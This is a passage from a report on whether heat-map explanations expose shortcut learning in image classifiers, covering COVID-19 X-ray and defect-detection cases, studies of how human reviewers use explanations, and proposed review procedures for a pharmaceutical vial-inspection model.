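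PubMedCLIP learned by matching medical pictures with their captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on it was 88.6% accurate, weighting both classes equally. LRP suggested that PubMedCLIP treated pictures of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text printed on them. The classifier's errors fit this explanation. It made no mistakes on the NIH pictures, but raised false alarms for 10 of the 25 COVID-free pictures (40%) from the other source, where text was a poor guide to the disease. With so few pictures, that rate is uncertain.

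A more direct test used CLIP, a related model for everyday photographs. LRP suggested that CLIP recognised garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the picture. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every truck picture, accuracy across eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it.

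Their other example, which is close to vial inspection, used photographs of bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood from MVTec-AD, a standard collection for finding manufacturing defects. Their model, D2Neighbors, compares each new picture with pictures of good products and adds up the squared differences at every pixel. A high total suggests a defect. Ordinary heat maps mostly highlighted the actual defect, with faint colour in the background. A version of LRP that separates coarse patterns from fine ones traced the background scores to fine, pixel-level detail.

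Faint colour can matter, for example when a defect covers 20 pixels that each differ by 0.5 from a good product, while fine texture makes 50,000 other pixels each differ by 0.01.

| | Difference squared, per pixel | Pixels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0.25 | 20 | 5 |
| Texture | 0.0001 | 50,000 | 5 |

The defect's pixels are 2,500 times as bright as the texture's on the heat map, but the two contribute equally to the score. Good products have the texture too and score about 5, so a factory might reject everything that scores above 7. If new software then smooths the pictures, the texture disappears, the defective product scores 5, and the factory accepts it.

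Kauffmann and colleagues simulated such a change by shrinking the photographs with a better method. The model then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, although the picture quality had improved. Blurring the pictures before they reached the model nearly removed the drop in its overall score. A reviewer with only the ordinary heat maps would have seen bright patches on real defects and probably approved the model.

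An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), reported that every defect detector it examined used the wrong features in at least some cases. It measured this by comparing heat maps with marked defects, which is weaker evidence because it depends on the maps being faithful.

### Four ways to confirm a shortcut

The researchers confirmed their suspicions by editing the suspect feature, testing on data where the shortcut fails, comparing subgroups, or retraining without the shortcut. None of these tests requires an attribution. The table shows these tests applied to the vial model, with a test set in which 98 of 100 contaminated vials come from line B.

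| Test | What the plant does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Changes line B to line A for a contaminated vial | Score falls from 0.90 to 0.40 |
| Other data | Tests 100 contaminated vials, 50 from each line | Model catches 50 instead of 98 |
| Subgroups | Splits the original test results by line | Model catches 98 of 98 from line B and 0 of 2 from line A |
| Retraining | Trains again with equal contamination on both lines | A model that learns to ignore the line catches particles on both |

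**Editing** is the only one of the four that tests a single prediction, so it comes closest to showing whether a particular vial was rejected for the right reasons. But it is hard to do well. An engineer can erase a code that line B prints and compare the effect with that of erasing random patches. If the line affects the lighting everywhere, as the hospital affected most areas of the X-rays, there is no single patch to erase.

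**Testing on other data** can reveal a problem that nobody suspected, but it doesn't show the cause. A lower score may also have a cause other than a shortcut, such as a different definition of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, and the gap in scores remained.

A good score on other data doesn't prove that a model is right for the right reasons either, because the same shortcut may exist there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from other hospitals, so a model that used sex as a clue might still score well there. If a second plant has the same worn part on its own line B, the vial model will pass its test there too.

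**Comparing subgroups** takes little work if the plant has recorded the line for each vial, but small groups provide weak evidence. A model that catches 75% of contaminated vials from line A would still miss both of the two in the test about 6% of the time. The plant also has to know which groups to compare. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's portable scanners stored pictures with black and white reversed, and a network could distinguish that department's pictures from the wards' without error. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only after looking through the pictures.

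Retraining shows what a model could learn from the data, but judging the old model's record still requires testing the old model. The retrained model may score lower on the original test data without being worse, because the shortcut inflated the earlier score. Deleting the shortcut can also fail. If the plant removes from the vial formula both terms that involve the line, every contaminated vial scores 0.40 and passes.

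### Agreement with radiologists

Many medical studies judge heat maps by whether they highlight the area a doctor would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven heat map methods on ten conditions. Two radiologists marked the correct areas, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays for comparison. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its brightest point fell inside the correct area 29.4% less often than the point chosen by the comparison group, and 65.9% less often for lung lesions. It was least accurate on areas that were small, complicated in shape or in several places.

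The model was very good at detecting medical devices such as tubes, with a score of 0.969, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heat map lay on the device in only 36% of cases. The model may have used other clues, or the heat map may have misrepresented what the model used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, included a comparison that used no model. They averaged the marked areas from earlier pictures to make a map of where the disease usually appears, and used that map for every patient. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the marked area.

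| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight heat-map methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method, XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, the average map beat seven of the eight methods, although it contained no information about the patient or the model. XRAI agreed best with the radiologists and was the only method that beat the average map for both diseases, but it failed the scrambling test. When Arun and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random numbers, XRAI's maps changed less than they normally differed between two patients.

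Researchers still use this kind of measure. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, reports how often the brightest point falls inside the markings from Saporta and colleagues' study. Its model, designed to be understandable without a separate explanation method, scored 0.907 on the ten conditions, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network. This supports Rudin's argument that understandable models need not be much less accurate, even for images.

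A heat map can highlight the right place even when the model relies on a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. The tube can lie in the area a radiologist would mark, so the heat map may look right. The model could then miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients don't yet have tubes. Tests at other hospitals might not reveal the problem, because those hospitals use chest tubes too.

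A model can also have good reasons when the heat map highlights something other than the defect. If a cracked vial has leaked, a model may correctly reject it because the liquid is too low, and the map would then highlight the surface of the liquid rather than the crack. Agreement between the map and an expert's marking is useful when the goal is to help someone find the defect, but Arun and colleagues recommend training a model to locate it instead of using a heat map, and the results in their table support this.

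### Why the cases don't give a success rate

These cases show that attributions can expose shortcuts nobody had suspected, most clearly the tag on the horse pictures and the padding around the aeroplanes. For COVID-19, researchers first saw poor scores in other hospitals, and heat maps then helped them find the causes. For pneumonia, the scores for each hospital provided most of the evidence of a shortcut.

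The published cases don't show how often attributions reveal shortcuts, because researchers have little reason to publish heat maps in which they noticed nothing, and usually don't know when they have missed something. Suppose 100 models each rely on a shortcut, reviewers find it from heat maps in ten of them, and they publish all ten cases. Readers would see ten successes and no failures, just as they would if reviewers had found the shortcut in 90 models and published only ten cases.

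The known misses were discovered only because another method found the shortcut. People looked at heat maps for all 20 classes and overlooked the padding, and the ordinary maps of the defect detector mostly highlighted real defects. False alarms are probably underreported too, because finding that a highlighted tag doesn't matter is less interesting to publish. Clark and colleagues want researchers to re-examine earlier success stories, since the highlighted features may simply have been conspicuous.

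A plant could collect better evidence from its own records. Whenever a customer complaint or subgroup test reveals a shortcut, the plant could check whether the stored heat maps had highlighted it. It could also count how many shortcuts suspected from heat maps were confirmed by an editing test.

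## Studies of people who review explanations

A heat map can help stop a bad model only if someone looks at it, notices that the highlighted feature is a poor reason for the decision, and acts on that. Researchers have tested how well people do this, and the results depend heavily on the task and the comparison group.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known favourable result comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

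In one study, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled pictures as huskies or wolves. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME explanations for the same pictures.

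| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students' answers changed a lot after they saw LIME's explanations, but the test was easy to pass. No control group looked at the pictures a second time without LIME, and asking students the same question twice can suggest to them that their first answer missed something. Every student also judged a bad classifier, so a student who distrusted all models would have got a perfect result.

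*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes a larger version with proper comparison groups. About 240 online participants studied 15 pictures of huskies and wolves with the model's answers, in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted its answers to seven new pictures without explanations. The model was wrong about half of the pictures, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky didn't help participants predict its answers. One group saw no explanations, and another saw maps of the parts of each picture that stood out, regardless of the model. Other participants did the same with leaves from two plant families and with two species of fox. The table shows how often people predicted the model's answer correctly after the last round.

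| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 79% | 59% |
| Map that ignores the model | 61% | 80% | 49% |
| Plain gradient | 73% | 82% | 58% |
| Integrated gradients | 73% | 85% | 58% |
| SmoothGrad | 78% | 86% | 61% |
| Grad-CAM | 84% | 82% | 54% |

This is good evidence that heat maps can help people discover a shortcut without being told about it. But snow fills much of the picture and is easy to name. For the foxes, where it is hard to tell what the model relies on, no method was significantly better than no explanation. The methods that did best in deletion tests were not the most useful to people, so a plant can't rely on those tests alone to choose a heat map for its reviewers.

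### Heat maps as an aid to inspection

The study with the setting most like a vial plant took place in a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had 48 workers check 200 product pictures each. They randomly assigned the workers to see either a model's quality score or the same score with a heat map. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of bad cases that people caught and the share of good cases that they passed.

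| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers' improvement is impressive, and they took no longer per picture. The radiologists also improved, but only because they followed more of the correct predictions. They overruled slightly fewer of the wrong predictions, although that difference may be due to chance.

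However, these people were looking for defects, and the map showed them where to look. They could then check the product itself, as the factory workers did by comparing it with a picture of a faultless one. A worker who follows the map to a crack in a vial and rejects the vial has made the right decision, even if the model responded to the code printed beside the crack. A reviewer under clause 8.2 of Annex 22 has to find out whether the model responded to the crack or the code.

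Other medical results are weaker. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

Some studies that favour explanations can't show whether the explanations improved people's judgment or just made them follow the AI's advice more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which that advice was correct, so anyone who accepted all of it would have scored perfectly.

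*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heat maps, found that the maps sometimes help people but quite often have no effect or even do harm. They helped less often when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. That is mildly encouraging for clause 8.2, which is about judging the AI.

Written explanations from a language model may help more with a diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to no AI support or to one of three kinds of answer. Physicians who read step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2% above the group without support. But this reasoning can help a doctor by listing relevant facts about the patient, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

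### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps protect people from a model that relies on the wrong evidence. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

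Their accuracy was 73.0% on two cases without AI. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. The researchers randomly chose who also saw heat maps. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

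With the biased model, clinicians were 2.3 points more accurate when they saw heat maps (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left them about four points less accurate than they were without any AI.

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Clinicians still followed its predictions even though its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. A doctor can't tell from a highlighted bone that the model is responding to age.

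The clinicians' job was to diagnose patients, and each saw only three biased cases. A reviewer with more cases and more time, whose job is to look for bad reasons behind a model's predictions, might do better.

The form of an explanation can also affect how quickly people accept advice. In 2022, 220 American physicians diagnosed eight chest X-rays each with simulated AI advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Some saw boxes around the relevant areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. When the advice was correct, the physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, and the difference was not significant. The boxes made physicians accept advice faster whether it was right or wrong. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand. Every participant saw one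 kind or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than no explanation.

### People who had to approve a model

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts income from census data, which is similar to the data in a loan application. They built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Five participants used SHAP on a model made of decision trees, and the other six used a readable model that adds up one curve per feature.

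On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One user of the readable model saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user concluded "All's good!" after running a separate test on age that matched the SHAP result.

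Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but was not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion or less likely to consider the model ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% rated its readiness as low.

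People read the readable model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and they were more sceptical of that model when the charts were scrambled. This supports Rudin's case for readable models. But the survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves and faced no consequences for approving a bad model.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave 54 people a task much closer to clause 8.2. The participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classification models. For each model, they saw pictures of four dog breeds with the predictions and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. Some models were normal, and others had a known defect. The table shows the median ratings for three models.

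| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, the normal model and the one that relied on the background got the same median rating. With the other two methods, people distinguished between the models, but only weakly. Most said the maps for the background model did not highlight what they had expected, and some recommended that model anyway.

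People rejected the other defective models more clearly, mainly because they saw wrong predictions. When a shortcut works on the test data, the predictions are correct, so people don't have that clue. The study has two weaknesses as a test of heat maps. Everyone saw them, so we can't tell how people would have done without them, and dog breeds are familiar enough that many people can spot a wrong label.

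### How reviewers go wrong

**Reviewers read the reason they expect into heat maps**, which mark an area without showing why it mattered. This can happen even with charts that name the features. One data scientist who saw a scrambled SHAP chart combined education, work, marriage and race into a story about high income that "makes actual sense".

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) tested how it affects studies in which people predict a model's answers to questions about a text. Two gradient-based methods seemed to help in the standard version, but the conclusions about which methods worked best changed when the researchers controlled for belief bias. If the model usually gives the sensible answer, a person can predict it without learning anything from the explanation. Similarly,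 a reviewer who knows that particles are grounds for rejection may describe the vial model's reasons convincingly without having learned them from its heat maps.

**Reviewers take a plausible explanation as a sign of a correct output.** *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of medical images, found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when its answer was wrong. The vial model could easily cause the same mistake when it accepts a contaminated vial from line A, because a reviewer who sees the particle highlighted may conclude that the model has properly accounted for it.

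In a review like the one in Annex 22, reviewers probably make the opposite inference more often, seeing a correct rejection and assuming that the reasons were fine. Most of the outputs in such a review are correct, and the quality testers mainly judged models by their outputs.

**Reviewers see one case at a time, but the pattern shows only across many.** Suppose a heat map highlights the code on a vial in 60% of pictures if the model relies on the code, and in 30% if the model ignores it, because the code stands out. If one model in ten relies on the code, a single map with a bright code raises the chance that the model is one of them from 10% to 18%. A reviewer who counts bright codes across 50 maps and rejects any model with 23 or more will wrongly reject about 1% of the models that ignore the code and miss about 2% of those that rely on it. This assumes that the maps vary independently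 and that the plant knows the 30% and 60% rates.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested explanations of single predictions and of whole models on people. Participants learned how a model distinguishes genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, then edited new reviews to lower the model's confidence in its answer. For BERT, an older language model, participants did no better with explanations of single predictions than with no explanations. A list of word scores for the whole model did help, although the scores came from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT.

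### A better review

The draft rules require a review but include no guidance on avoiding any of these mistakes. A plant could guard against them by listing beforehand the features a model should use, testing its reviewers on models with known faults, and having them look at many cases together.

Before anyone sees a heat map, the process expert lists what can justify a rejection, such as a particle, a crack or a missing stopper, and what can't, such as a printed code or the conveyor belt. This makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards. If the heat map highlights something that is not on the list, or an area that contains both a crack and a code, an engineer edits the picture and runs the model again.

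Ribeiro and colleagues tested something similar with simulated reviewers. They added ten meaningless features to their data that seemed informative in training and validation but not in the final test. They then trained pairs of models that were almost equally accurate in validation but differed by at least five percentage points in the final test. A program flagged any meaningless feature that appeared in the explanations it was given, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on such features. It chose the model that was more accurate in the final test more often with LIME than with a simpler explanation method. But people may rationalize a bad feature, which the program does not do, and none of the user studies above tested whether a list made in advance stops them.

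The plant trains some models with a deliberately added shortcut and some without, and reviewers judge them alongside the real one without knowing which is which. Including good models, which lack the shortcut, makes it possible to identify reviewers who reject everything. Suppose three reviewers each judge ten bad and ten good models, and one in ten of the models the plant develops is bad.

| Reviewer | Bad models rejected | Good models rejected | Share of approved models that are bad |
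|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10% |
| Suspicious of nearly everything | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5% |
| More selective | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5% |

Approval by either of the last two reviewers halves the risk, but the suspicious one also rejects most of the good models. Testing with ten models of each kind gives only a rough estimate, so a reviewer who catches six of ten bad models might catch between about 30% and 85% in the long run.

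Adebayo and colleagues showed that such a test is practical and can expose weak reviewing. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a version with a control group that sees only the predictions. A plant should include such a group, because 12 of the 27 students had thought of the snow or background before they saw any explanation, and the plant can't measure what the heat maps add without a control group. As with the dry run, the result applies only to the kinds of shortcut that the plant deliberately introduced.

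The plant can also mix in false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a study in which clinicians unknowingly received explanations with shuffled scores in ten cases. The plant could attach the heat map of one vial to the photograph of another. If a reviewer approves the mismatched pair, the plant has little reason to trust their other approvals.

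**Reviewing many cases together** has the best evidence from people of the three measures. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to choose between two classifiers that separate texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One relied partly on names and email headers, and scored 94.0% on its own test data but 57.3% on new websites. The other, a cleaned-up version, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Each worker saw explanations of both models for six documents, with six words per explanation. Most chose the model that did better on new websites, although the other had the higher ordinary test score. Workers chose correctly more often when software had picked documents that together covered the important words than when it had picked them at random.

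In a further experiment, workers with no training in machine learning deleted words they considered irrelevant, and the software retrained the model without those words. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes in total and made the model considerably more accurate on the new websites.

Words are easy to review because each highlighted feature is already named, and a reviewer knows that a sender's name has nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to pick a representative set of pictures. For vials, the plant could sort the heat maps by production line and highlighted area, then count how often each area is bright in the heat maps for the real model and for the models with known faults.

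None of these studies combined all three measures, but a plant could try them together with fairly little reviewer time. A reviewer who checked 50 heat maps for each of 20 practice models would look at 1,000 maps. That would take under an hour and a half at the five seconds per picture that the Siemens workers needed, or about a working day at a more careful 30 seconds.
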